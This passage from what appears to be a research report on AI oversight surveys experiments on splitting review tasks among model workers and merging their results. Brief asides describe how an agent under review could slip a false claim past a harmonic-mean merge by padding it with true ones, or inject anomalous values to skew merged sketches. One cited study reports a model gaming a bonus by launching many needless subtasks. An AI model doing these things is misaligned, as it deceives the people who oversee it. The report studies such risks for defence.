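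Their hardest test is Oolong-Pairs, with 20 questions whose answers are lists of pairs of entries. Nearly every pair in the text matters. The score penalises both wrong pairs in the list and right pairs missing from it. The inputs are 32,000 tokens long:

| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Running summaries | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Code, without further model calls | 43.9 | 17.3 |
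| Code and one level of calls | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 21.1 |

The method in the second row may never have summarised anything on inputs of this length, because it summarises only when the context fills up, and GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens. If so, the second row only repeats the first and is not evidence that summaries lose information about pairs. The theorems do predict that short summaries lose the information needed to answer some questions about pairs, such as whether any two statements contradict each other.

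Much of GPT-5's improvement came from code alone, probably because of the task's structure. If the answer depends only on each entry's label, user and date, a table of those is a summary that merges exactly and is much shorter than the text. With 500 entries there are almost 125,000 pairs, which a program can check instantly but a model can't write out one by one. The recursive system keeps the information in a table and has a program compare the rows. Its summary still grows with the number of entries, so it doesn't get around any lower bound.

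The model calls help on tasks that require reading the text. On ordinary Oolong questions with 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44 alone, 36 with code but no model calls, and 56 with one level of calls. Without those calls, the systems tended to label texts by looking for keywords.

The benefit of deeper recursion is less clear. Labelling the entries and comparing them in code needs only one level, so the theorems don't explain why GPT-5 kept improving up to three levels. With only 20 questions, some of the gain may be chance. Qwen3-Coder did no better with more levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent programming errors, since each added level is another chance to make one. On average, GPT-5's answers cost 33 to 39 cents with recursive calls, 16 cents from the model alone, and 69 cents with code but no further calls.

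How the model divides the task also matters. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems with interdependent parts. The model solved 39% alone, 51% when it could write code and call copies of itself, and 66% when the prompt also contained hints on how to decompose the problems. On the mathematics problems, its score fell from 26% alone to 6% when it could delegate without hints, but rose to 32% with them. The model had the same ability to delegate in both cases, so the drop came from how it chose to split the work.

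Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, go a step further and give each copy its own files, search tools and ability to run code. A parent agent writes a script that launches the copies in parallel and collects their results. On 199 synthetic Oolong questions with up to 4 million tokens of text, the systems scored as follows:

| System | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole text | GPT-5 | 59.2 |
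| Recursive language model | GPT-5 | 64.4 |
| Single coding agent | GPT-5 | 71.8 |
| Recursive agents with tools | GPT-5 | 81.4 |
| Recursive agents with tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8 |

The first three scores come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. Lumer and colleagues also report that every run launched copies, but also that the parent answered alone in a few runs. Still, the same model scored 22 points higher when it used many small readings and a script than when it used one long reading.

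Once a program does the adding, the workers' errors matter more. The recursive system with GPT-5 scored 87 on questions whose answer is a label but 69 on questions whose answer is a number. If workers mislabel 1% of the entries in one of the documents, which has 1,772, about 18 labels are wrong. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the rest will rarely change which label is most common, but they can easily change an exact count. Oolong multiplies the score by 0.75 for each unit of error, so a count that is off by ten earns 0.06 points out of 1. Such errors would matter less to a company that wants the number of violations to within 2%, as long as violations are common enough for errors in both directions to cancel.

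### Parallel and sequential work

The systems described so far used models that were not specifically trained to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide when to hand a subtask to a copy of themselves and how to use the result. They compared each model with a version of it trained to work alone.

One test is a crafting game in which an agent makes an item from ingredients, some of which it may first have to make. Separate ingredients can be made at the same time, so the theorems allow a large speedup. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 20% of the hardest tasks alone and 88% with copies of itself. On the hard tasks solved both ways, the model and its copies took nearly three times as many steps in total but finished in 73 seconds instead of 180. This matches the theorem that more agents can shorten the time taken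 but can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor.

Another test used research questions in which each search depends on what the last one found. The recursive agent answered 40% of the 50 questions correctly, compared with 24% for the single agent, but took about 18 times as long on the questions both got right. Only 1.6% of its calls to copies of itself ran at the same time as others, as one would expect when searches depend on each other, whereas 84% did in the crafting game. Running the searches in sequence doesn't explain the whole delay, because the recursive agent also took an average of 121 steps, while the single agent took 5.

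On the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, recursion raised the average score from 20 to 32. This comparison favours the recursive agent, because the 32,000-token training limit kept the single agent from ever reading a full transcript, so it learned to rely on keyword searches. Nearly all of the recursive agent's successful runs used just one level of copies, which fits a task where workers read separate pieces and a parent adds up what they found.

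The training reward also affects how a model splits its work. Gandhi and colleagues tried one bonus for the share of subtasks that the copies completed and another for the number completed. With the second bonus, the model launched many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success on the main task collapsed.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a much broader study, tests whether results like these carry over to ordinary agent work. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the computation that a single agent could use alone.

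Teams of agents with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. This is a relative gain, such as a score rising from 40% to 72%. On a planning game in which each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better than a single agent on web browsing.

The theorems correctly predict the direction of the effect, but proving that sequential work can't go faster doesn't show that it will go worse. The loss occurs because the agents share a token budget, so the tokens they use for messages aren't available for the problem. The planning benchmark, PlanCraft, is a crafting game like the one in which Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agents did well. Those agents were trained to delegate and could take many more steps than a single agent, while Kim and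 colleagues used existing models on a fixed budget. Whether a team beats a single agent therefore depends on training and budget as well as on the task.

These benchmarks also test the theorems less directly than sorting or counting does. Nobody has worked out how much information one part of a financial analysis must pass to another, so "divides easily" is an unproven judgment about the task. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicts the best kind of team for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. It also suggests that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent gets more than about 45% of a task right.

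How teams merged their results had a large effect on errors. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors multiplied by 17.2 when agents worked independently and their results were combined without being checked, and by 4.4 when a central coordinator checked the results first.

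## Experiments on judging text in pieces

No formula gives the right verdict on whether a critic approved of a film, or the right summary of a novel, the way a program can compute the largest number in a list. Researchers can still test faithfulness on short texts by having one person read the whole text and comparing that person's verdict with the one assembled from pieces.

### One step of an argument at a time

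Ought ran such a test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert who had read the review added quotes that undermined each step.

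The judges hadn't read the review. At depth 0, they saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal. At depth 2, the argument had several subclaims, each with its own quotes. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how well the quotes supported one subclaim. A depth-2 argument had 4.2 steps on average, and at least four people judged each step.

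The system accepted a claim only if every step passed, so the merge was an AND. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on arguments about 49 reviews, and the results for depths 0 and 1 include two more reviews:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

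The expert is the careful evaluator who sees everything, so the last column measures faithfulness directly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. At depth 2 the system almost never accepted a false claim, but it also rejected most of the true ones, partly because the AND requires every step to be accepted. If judges accept each sound step 80% of the time and their errors are independent, an argument with four sound steps passes only 41% of the time.

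The true accuracy is probably lower than the table suggests, because Ought chose how to combine the judgments on each step after seeing the data, separately for each depth. Two other settings for combining them gave 59% and 55% at depth 2. The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. The results also don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1. Some depth-2 judges had up to 600 characters to read instead of 400.

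Ought lists other weaknesses. Its employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and picked ones that suited a depth-2 argument. The instructions changed slightly during the experiment, and some judges saw more than one step of the same argument. The claims were also close to statements in the reviews, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder inferences.

One error involved the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Details scattered through the review make clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but those details would not easily fit into a short quote. The error came from splitting the review, because even a perfect judge would have lacked the context.

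Under one setting, the system accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political* message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer was pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could only reply with quotes, and no quote from the review could show what the argument lacked.

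The same setting rejected 12 true claims, six of them because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a critic can show that a film is good through two paragraphs of description without saying so in any single sentence.

### Ten minutes per person

In late 2018, before it switched to factored evaluation, Ought tested whether people could *solve* problems in pieces (*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans, 2020). The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

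The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Fifteen of the problems got no more than 50 minutes of work, which might not have been enough for one person either. Goldhaber and Evans conclude that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone, but they made no rigorous comparison.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours. One wrong line of code remained at the end because no player could find it in their ten minutes. A player on other problems recalled receiving ten pages of notes and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read what others had tried. This player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The notes were the only summary passed from one player to the next, and nobody had decided in advance what the notes should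 contain. After watching the players, Goldhaber advised deciding first what each part of the work should return.

In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth cited the relay as evidence that people are bad at factoring problems. He thought this was obvious to anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people. In his experience, a product designer who can program does much better than a designer and an engineer who have to explain things to each other. He also argued that a scheme that keeps splitting tasks will produce a huge number of subproblems, and that a single one that people can't split could make the scheme fail.

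Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that he had predicted the failure, because ten minutes is too short to pass on an understanding of a hard problem. He expected copies of one AI model to do better than a human bureaucracy, because their designers could work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas an organisation has to teach each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that testing such protocols on people should then be a high priority.

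Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, pointed out that economists trace most inefficiency in organisations to conflicting interests, which copies with the same goal wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing. He also worried that the most persuasive messages would travel furthest up a tree of workers, whether or not they were true.

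The relay experiment is too small and informal to settle this dispute. The theorems show that some tasks split and others don't, so the disagreement is about how many important tasks are of each kind. The relay also tested solving problems, whereas an overseer only has to judge solutions. Checking was trivial for the relay's problems because Project Euler's website checks any answer automatically. But Wentworth's worry about persuasive messages applies to a review, at least when workers send free text and a merger decides which findings to include.

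### Summaries of summaries

A relay is a chain in which each worker revises the previous worker's notes. Language models can summarise a book in the same way or by merging separate summaries in a tree.

Wu and colleagues used a tree in which a first-level merge typically combined 10 to 13 summaries of passages. One of their examples is Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The best human summary covers his childhood, law school, marriage and time in the Senate before it reaches the 2008 election. The best summary from the fully trained model starts with his winning the presidency and omits everything before that. The best summary from a model trained only to imitate people doesn't mention that he won an election, and it introduces a woman called Laura, who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

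A reader who has the whole tree of summaries can trace a fact in the final summary back to its passage. If a fact is missing, the reader has to start at the passage and work upwards to find where it disappeared. The cause may also lie below the level where the loss becomes visible. Wu and colleagues found that more training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level up, so better inputs alone can make the merging step look better.

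Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, compared a tree with a chain. They had GPT-4 summarise 100 recently published books, which averaged 190,000 tokens, in chunks of 4,096 tokens. In the chain, the model read the chunks in order and kept updating one running summary, which it compressed whenever it got too long. They thought that the tree might produce more confusing summaries, since it summarises late chapters without knowing what came before. Instead, annotators marked 840 confusing passages in the summaries from the chain and only 353 in those from the tree. These are the rates per 100 sentences for the main types of error:

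| Error | Chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained person, object or place | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Unclear event | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |

One likely reason is that the chain rewrites its summary more often. A book of average length has 47 chunks, so the description of a character introduced in the first chunk goes through 46 updates, any of which can keep the name but drop the explanation of who the character is. In the tree, the same description goes through only a few merges. The chain's summaries were more detailed, though, and annotators sometimes preferred them for that reason.

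The annotators read the summaries but not the books, so they could notice an unexplained name but not a missing subplot. Chang and colleagues say they measured coherence, not accuracy. If a company judged reports on its agent this way, a coherent report that left out the only violation would get a perfect score.

Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so these error counts are out of date. The choice between a chain and a tree still matters for records too long for any model.

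### Order and grouping

A chain and a tree group the same chunks differently, so they would give the same summary if merging text were associative. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that merging isn't associative, but their two methods also used different prompts, and the chain merged each chunk into a summary that already covered everything before it.

No published experiment seems to have changed only how a language model's merges were grouped while keeping the texts, their order and the instructions fixed. *SimMerge* (2026) tests something similar for merging model weights, but not texts. A test on texts would need few resources. A tester could merge eight reports with the same prompt, both as a tree and as a chain, and then ask the same questions about both results. Because models can give different outputs for identical inputs, the tester would have to run each version several times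 and check whether the answers differ more between groupings than within one.

Researchers have tested the effect of order more often. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) uses tasks in which order should make no difference, such as summarising critics' opinions of a film or the studies in a systematic review, which combines all the research on one question. The models received each set of studies in 100 different orders. For some reviews, whether the summary reported a significant result depended on the order. GPT-4 varied less than most of the other models, and one system was unaffected because its design ignores order.

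*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) also reports the effect in a more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model summarized 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour, one neutral and one against, with each set given in all six possible orders. By one measure of similarity in meaning, the summaries were closest to whichever article came first, and the second and third positions didn't differ from each other. A model that merges workers' reports might similarly lean towards the first one.

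*LaMSUM* (2024), a system for summarising people's reports of harassment, reduces this effect by shuffling the posts in each chunk into several random orders. A model chooses the most important posts from each ordering, and the system combines the choices by voting. Because the model is supposed to copy posts rather than write new text, the system can compare each chosen post with the originals and replace an altered one with its closest match. This method takes several model calls per chunk, and shuffling an agent's record would lose the order of events unless each entry has a timestamp.

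### Splitting a text into claims

Many automatic fact-checkers split a text into short claims, look up evidence for each claim, and merge the verdicts. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested whether splitting actually helps. They tried three ways of splitting with checkers of different strengths. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives true and false texts equal weight, so guessing scores 50%:

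| Texts | Checker | No split | Best split | Worst split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore (weak) | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| | MiniCheck (stronger) | 80.0% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| Longer answers from ChatGPT | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| | GPT-4o mini (strongest) | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting raises scores by about two points at best and lowers them by nearly nine at worst. It tends to help when the checker is weak or the text is long. To test the effect of length, Hu and colleagues added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia claim. MiniCheck's score without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and all three ways of splitting then improved it slightly.

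They explain the pattern with a simple trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, $e$ the error from looking up evidence once, and $E$ the larger error from splitting the text and looking up evidence for every claim. Splitting helps if

$$A(k_{\text{claim}})(1 - E) > A(k_{\text{whole}})(1 - e)$$

For illustration, if $e$ = 5% and $E$ = 15%, a weak checker that gets 60% of whole texts and 75% of short claims right goes from 57% to 64% overall accuracy when the text is split. A strong checker that gets 85% and 88% right drops from 81% to 75%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two error rates, so the formula explains their results only after the fact.

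Splitting a text into too many claims can also reduce accuracy. In a test on texts of one to nine sentences, the best number of claims was never higher than the number of sentences. For nine-sentence texts, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. For single sentences, it fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims.

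The errors depended on the splitting method's goal. The method that made claims as small as possible produced redundant ones, and some that were hard to interpret alone. A method that kept only checkable claims tended to leave out context. Splitting can also lose the connection between two facts. Suppose an agent reports that it deleted a file because a customer asked it to. A checker could confirm both the deletion and the request, even if the agent had deleted the file for another reason before the request arrived. Some of these errors can be fixed. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for errors in the claims and rewrite them, the 57.9% in the table rose to 67.0%.

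Their merge can also lose the answer, because an agent could hide a false claim among enough true ones. They scored each text by the harmonic mean of its claims' scores, an average that low scores pull down strongly, and accepted the text if the result was above 0.5. They chose this over the lowest score because one mistake by the checker could then have decided the verdict. Suppose a text contains one false claim, which scores 0.1, and three true claims, which score 0.95 each. The harmonic mean is 0.30, so the text fails. If the same true content is split into nine claims that each score 0.95, the mean rises to 0.51 and the text passes.

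### Answering questions separately

Fact-checkers can also split a claim into questions. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, point out that such questions often contain unchecked assumptions. For the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928, a model might generate the question "Which film won?" Their method first checks whether there were any Oscars in 1928, and there were none.

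The method beat checking the claim directly by 0.7 to 6.6 points, depending on the dataset and the prompt. Most of the gain came from simply using questions. On the simpler of the two datasets, rewriting the questions to remove assumptions lowered the score under two of three prompts.

The model that gave the verdict saw all the questions and all the evidence, so the reading was not divided. When Roy Dipta and Ferraro added a separate step to answer the questions first, the results often got worse. They suspect wrong answers led to errors in the final check. The questions seem to have worked as a checklist for one reader, so this result is weak support for giving each question to a different worker.

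In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues did give each subquestion to a fresh copy of the model. So far in this report, "faithful" has described verdicts that match a careful evaluator's. Radhakrishnan and colleagues instead call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Either kind of faithfulness can exist without the other.

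They tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step. In another, it wrote and answered subquestions in a single context, so it could still see the original question. In the third, each copy saw only its own subquestion, and the model then chose an answer based on the copies' replies:

| | Step by step | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
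|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answer changes after a mistake is planted in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt favours a wrong answer | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

The second row shows how much the final answer depends on the written reasoning. If the answer rarely changes with the reasoning, reading the reasoning reveals little about why the model chose that answer. The third row shows one advantage of giving workers only a subquestion. In some of the tests, the user suggested a wrong answer, which can't sway these workers because they never see it.

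Using separate contexts also lowered accuracy by about four points. This is an average, so it doesn't show how often the divided system and the single reader disagreed about the same question. A company would need that number to know whether the system was faithful in the first sense.

### Rounding between merges

The loss caused by the merge itself is usually hard to isolate. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* (Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues, 2026) measured it by changing only the merge. Several language models each labelled 474 reviews of four London restaurants ten times, on a five-step scale from "very negative" (0) to "very positive" (4). The researchers averaged each model's ten labels for a review, then averaged the results across each restaurant's reviews, either keeping fractions or rounding to the nearest label along the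 way.

Rounding the average at every stage made all four London restaurants come out as "positive", whichever model had read the reviews, and left only one or two different values among twelve restaurants in Madrid. When only the score of each review was rounded and later averages kept their fractions, the four London restaurants still had different values. With about 100 reviews per restaurant, many of the early rounding errors cancel, but no later average can undo the final rounding. However, with one model, early rounding changed the winner from The Ivy to J. Sheekey.

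Rounding can make a verdict look more reliable without adding any information. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues repeatedly drew a new random group from the reviewers and checked whether the same restaurant won. With one model, the original winner won 54% of the time when they used fractions and 71% when they rounded each review's median label. Rounding had made the winner less sensitive to who was in the group.

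The differences that fractions preserve may also be due to chance. The leading restaurants in London were ahead by 0.02 to 0.13 points, but with 132 reviewers, only a lead of at least 0.25 would have been clear. There is no clear winner in the reviewers' own star ratings either, so a tie was a reasonable verdict on these four restaurants. But rounding at the end would also have produced a tie between restaurants with averages of 2.6 and 3.4, a difference large enough to be clear.

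## Evidence from data systems in use

Companies have merged partial results every day for more than two decades, on computers that fail, restart and finish their work in no fixed order. Their experience shows which merging mistakes people make and which fixes work.

### An optional step in MapReduce

*MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes Google's method for spreading work over many computers. A programmer writes a map function, which reads a piece of the data and produces pairs of keys and values, and a reduce function, which merges all the values that share a key. To count an agent's messages to each customer, map would produce the customer's name and the number 1 for every message, and reduce would add up the 1s for each name.

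Sending every pair across the network is slow, so programmers can add a combiner, which merges values on each computer first. Five hundred 1s for Ana are then sent as a single 500. Lin (2013) explains in *Monoidify! Monoids as a Design Principle for Efficient MapReduce Algorithms* that Hadoop, a widely used open-source version of MapReduce, may run the combiner once, several times or not at all, so the answer has to be the same in every case.

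Lin uses the example of an average, where each computer has to send on a sum and a count, as with the violation rates earlier, and shows that it is easy to make a mistake in doing this. Suppose map produces plain numbers, the combiner turns them into pairs of sum and count, and the reducer adds up the pairs. This works only if the combiner runs exactly once. If it doesn't run, the reducer receives plain numbers instead of pairs, and if it runs twice, the second run receives pairs instead of plain numbers. In the correct version, map produces pairs from the start, so a 7 becomes (7, 1). Every merge then takes in and produces pairs, and the reducer divides the total sum by the total count once, at the end.

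By analogy, workers and mergers in a tree of reviewers should report in the same format, and only the last step should turn the result into a verdict. If workers send tables of findings and the first merger turns two tables into a paragraph, the next merger can't treat that paragraph as another table.

### Who checks the merge

Programmers are usually responsible for making sure the merge is correct. MongoDB, a database company, gives users of its map-reduce feature a tutorial for checking their own reduce functions, including whether the order of the values affects the result. *An Executable Sequential Specification for Spark Aggregation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2017) reports that Spark's documentation describes its requirements only informally.

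A precise description of Spark shows how a starting value can make a total wrong. Spark's basic aggregation function starts from this value when it processes each piece and again when it merges the results. Suppose a company wants a total that includes an opening balance of $500 and enters 500 as the starting value. With 1,000 pieces, the function counts the opening balance 1,001 times, adding $500,500 instead of $500. The version that merges in a tree counts it 1,000 times. The company should use zero, the neutral element for addition, as the starting value and add the opening balance once, after the merge.

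Addition can give different answers when it is split up and merged. Chen, Hong and colleagues used a function from Spark's machine-learning library to estimate the integral of $x^{73}$ from −2 to 2. The correct answer is 0 because the negative and positive halves cancel, but repeated runs on the same input returned results from −8,192 to 12,288. Computers usually store such numbers to about 16 digits and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With only three digits, 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 4 if the thousands cancel first. The errors were tiny compared with the two halves, which are each about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ in size, but large compared with their sum. A company adding up payments and refunds can avoid this by storing them as whole numbers of cents.

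*On procedural and declarative programming in MapReduce* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2015) describes a system in which Google's analysts send values to ready-made output tables, which merge them. Each type of table must have an associative and commutative merge. The most common types compute sums, maximums, samples, unique items, top items and quantiles. Google added more types as its needs grew.

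The success of these tables doesn't show that most questions can be split. According to the post, some questions can't be answered with an output table, and people presumably used other tools for those. The same applies to any system built for merging, because people use it for jobs that suit it. Its failures are more informative, since they happen even on tasks that people expected to split well.

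A fixed list of merges cannot cover every task. Yu, Gunda and Isard (2009), in *Distributed Aggregation for Data-Parallel Computing*, note that tasks such as multiplying matrices and following connections in a network typically need more sophisticated merges than the traditional ones. Programmers then have to write their own.

### Merges that depend on order

*Nondeterminism in MapReduce Considered Harmful?* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) examined how well programmers do this in practice by studying reduce functions that Microsoft was running in production. Values can reach such a function in a different order on each run, so a function that isn't commutative may give different answers on the same data.

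Chen, Song and Wu (2016), in *The Commutativity Problem of the MapReduce Framework*, report that 58% of the 507 functions they studied were not commutative. The programs had already been through months of code review, testing and experiments with real data, but the programmers confirmed that five of the functions still had bugs caused by their dependence on order.

That is less than 2% of the order-dependent functions. Xiao and colleagues found that many of the others were mostly harmless, for example because of unstated properties of the data. A function might keep the first postal address it receives for each customer, which is harmless as long as every customer has only one address. Once a customer moves and the data contain two addresses, the function may return either one. The program hasn't changed, and tests on the old data would still pass.

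Overseers have less reason to rely on such properties. The agent under review produces the data, and a newer model may behave differently from the one the company used to test its merges. An agent with something to hide could also break a property on purpose.

Order-dependent functions were much rarer in a collection of public code. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *J-ReCoVer*, tested 118 reduce functions from the code-sharing sites GitHub and Bitbucket. Of these, 106 were commutative, nine were not, and their tool couldn't handle the other three. The difference may be partly because they kept only functions that work on numbers. Neither study gives a reliable estimate for merges of written reports.

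No program can decide for every possible reduce function whether input order matters, but J-ReCoVer settles most practical cases in two ways. It tries to prove that swapping two neighbouring inputs never changes the result, which is enough because a series of such swaps can produce any order. It also runs the function on short lists of random numbers and on shuffled copies of them. This test exposed all nine order-dependent functions within seconds. Random lists can reveal problems that don't show up in real data, because they lack the real data's unstated properties. For the same reason, the test also flags functions that would never cause trouble in practice.

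A company could shuffle the reports to run the same test on a language model that merges them, as long as it allows for the ordinary variation in the model's output.

### Percentiles with a stated error

Engineers who run online services often want to know the 99th percentile of response times. Short summaries of separate parts of the data can't be merged to get the exact figure. Druid, an analytics database, and similar systems therefore store a small approximate summary, called a quantile sketch, for each segment of the data and merge the sketches when someone runs a query.

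Gan, Bailis and Charikar (2020), in *Storyboard*, describe a system at Microsoft that stores one sketch for every five minutes of data. They looked at about 130,000 queries for quantiles and 33,000 for the most frequent items. More than half covered more than a day, and so spanned at least 288 of these five-minute segments.

By default, each quantile sketch in Druid takes up about 10 kilobytes and has a rank error of 2%, so the reported 99th percentile of request times may be anything from the 97th percentile to the slowest time. That may be accurate enough for engineers who want to see whether a service is getting slower.

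Merging these sketches leaves the error unchanged. In Gan and colleagues' example, merging twelve five-minute sketches, each with an error of 12%, gives an error of 12% for the whole hour. A single sketch of the hour using the same total space would have an error of 1%, but it couldn't be used to answer questions about shorter periods.

*Storyboard* reduces error by making each new sketch compensate for the errors in earlier ones. If five sketches in a row have underestimated how often an item occurs, the next one can overestimate it. On industrial data, methods of this type reduced the error for time intervals by a factor of up to 25. But workers who reviewed their pieces separately couldn't use these methods, because each worker would need to know the errors in the sketches before theirs.

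Some engineers give up a useful guarantee for speed. *Efficient Mergeable Quantile Sketches using Moments* (Gan, Ding and Bailis, 2018) describes a system that receives billions of measurements a day from devices and apps. The system keeps a separate sketch for each of hundreds of thousands of combinations of app version, operating system and hardware, so computing a percentile over two weeks can require half a billion merges. At one microsecond per merge, that takes more than eight minutes, while the sketch proposed in the paper takes about 15 seconds.

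The moments sketch stores the number of values, the smallest and largest, and the averages of the values, their squares, their cubes and so on. Summaries of separate parts of the data merge exactly, with each average weighted by its count. The error comes when a program estimates the full distribution from these few numbers. The proven limit on that error is orders of magnitude larger than the errors Gan, Ding and Bailis observed, so relying on the sketch's usual accuracy means assuming that new data will resemble the old. Accuracy also falls when the data contain very large anomalous values, which an agent could produce deliberately.

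Their tests also show why mergeability matters in practice. They divided 81 million measurements of internet traffic in Milan into groups of 100, made a sketch of each group, and merged them all. The Greenwald–Khanna sketch, for which no fully mergeable version is known, lost accuracy at every merge, and giving it more space did not eliminate its error.

### Language models as map and reduce

*Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) applies map and reduce to documents. Users of its open-source system, DocETL, describe each step in ordinary language, and a language model carries it out. A public defender's office in California uses DocETL to study circumstances that can lengthen a sentence, such as threatening someone with a firearm. The lawyers want to know whether courts apply these factors fairly across racial groups. They instruct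 the model to list each factor, with evidence, from tens of thousands of pages of police reports and trial transcripts.

DocETL's optimizer, MOAR, uses language-model agents to rewrite such instructions. One type of rewrite cuts a long document into chunks, adds context to each from elsewhere in the document, runs the instruction on every chunk, and merges the results in a reduce step. Another splits the question of whether an email comes from an executive *and* discusses fraud into two questions and merges the answers with AND. Others replace a model's work with ordinary code. The agents choose among more than 30 types of rewrite and write the new instructions. When Wei and colleagues gave an agent the full details of every type at once, it struggled to choose well, so agents now see short descriptions first and look up the details of the one they pick.

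In a conventional database, rewriting a query is supposed to leave the answer unchanged, so the optimizer only has to look for the most efficient version. MOAR's rewrites are often meant to change the answer, because the original instruction may produce mistakes. MOAR tests each new version on sample documents and scores the results with a measure the user chooses, such as agreement with known right answers or another model's judgment.

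For the public defenders' task, the best version was the 46th that MOAR explored. Four rewrites led to it. They switched to a cheaper model, split the input into chunks, and improved the instructions for the map step and then for the reduce step. This version found the factors more accurately than the original instruction and cost less. Across six tasks, MOAR was on average 27% more accurate than the next-best optimizer.

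A good score on a sample doesn't show that a rewrite preserves every answer. A small sample will probably miss a rare failure, and even if it caught one, a single failure would barely change the average score. A sample can test whether at least 95% of the reported factors are correct, which is what the public defenders want, but it gives much less assurance to a company looking for a single violation.

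Wei and colleagues also found that they couldn't choose the best map step without considering the reduce step that follows. A map step that extracts short quotes may be more accurate by itself, but one that includes more of the surrounding text may give a better final result if the reduce step can use the extra text to remove duplicates and false alarms. MOAR therefore scores whole pipelines instead of separate steps. Similarly, a company that chose its reviewers only by the accuracy of their separate reports could pick those whose reports leave out information needed to merge them.

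## Which oversight tasks have the needed structure

A company can test a pipeline on sample documents, but it would rather know whether the task can be split before building one. The theorems suggest five questions that could help it find out. No published work seems to apply these theorems to oversight in general, so the test, the worked answers and the classification below are inferences.

1. What must a summary keep? Apply the interchangeability test. A single pair of pieces with the same summary but different effects on the verdict rules out the format.
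2. Does the summary grow with the piece? Compare what a worker would have to send about 100 actions and about 10,000. A total gains about two digits, but a list of promises gets 100 times as long.
3. What error is tolerable? An estimate of how often something happens can absorb a few mistakes. A verdict on whether it ever happened can't.
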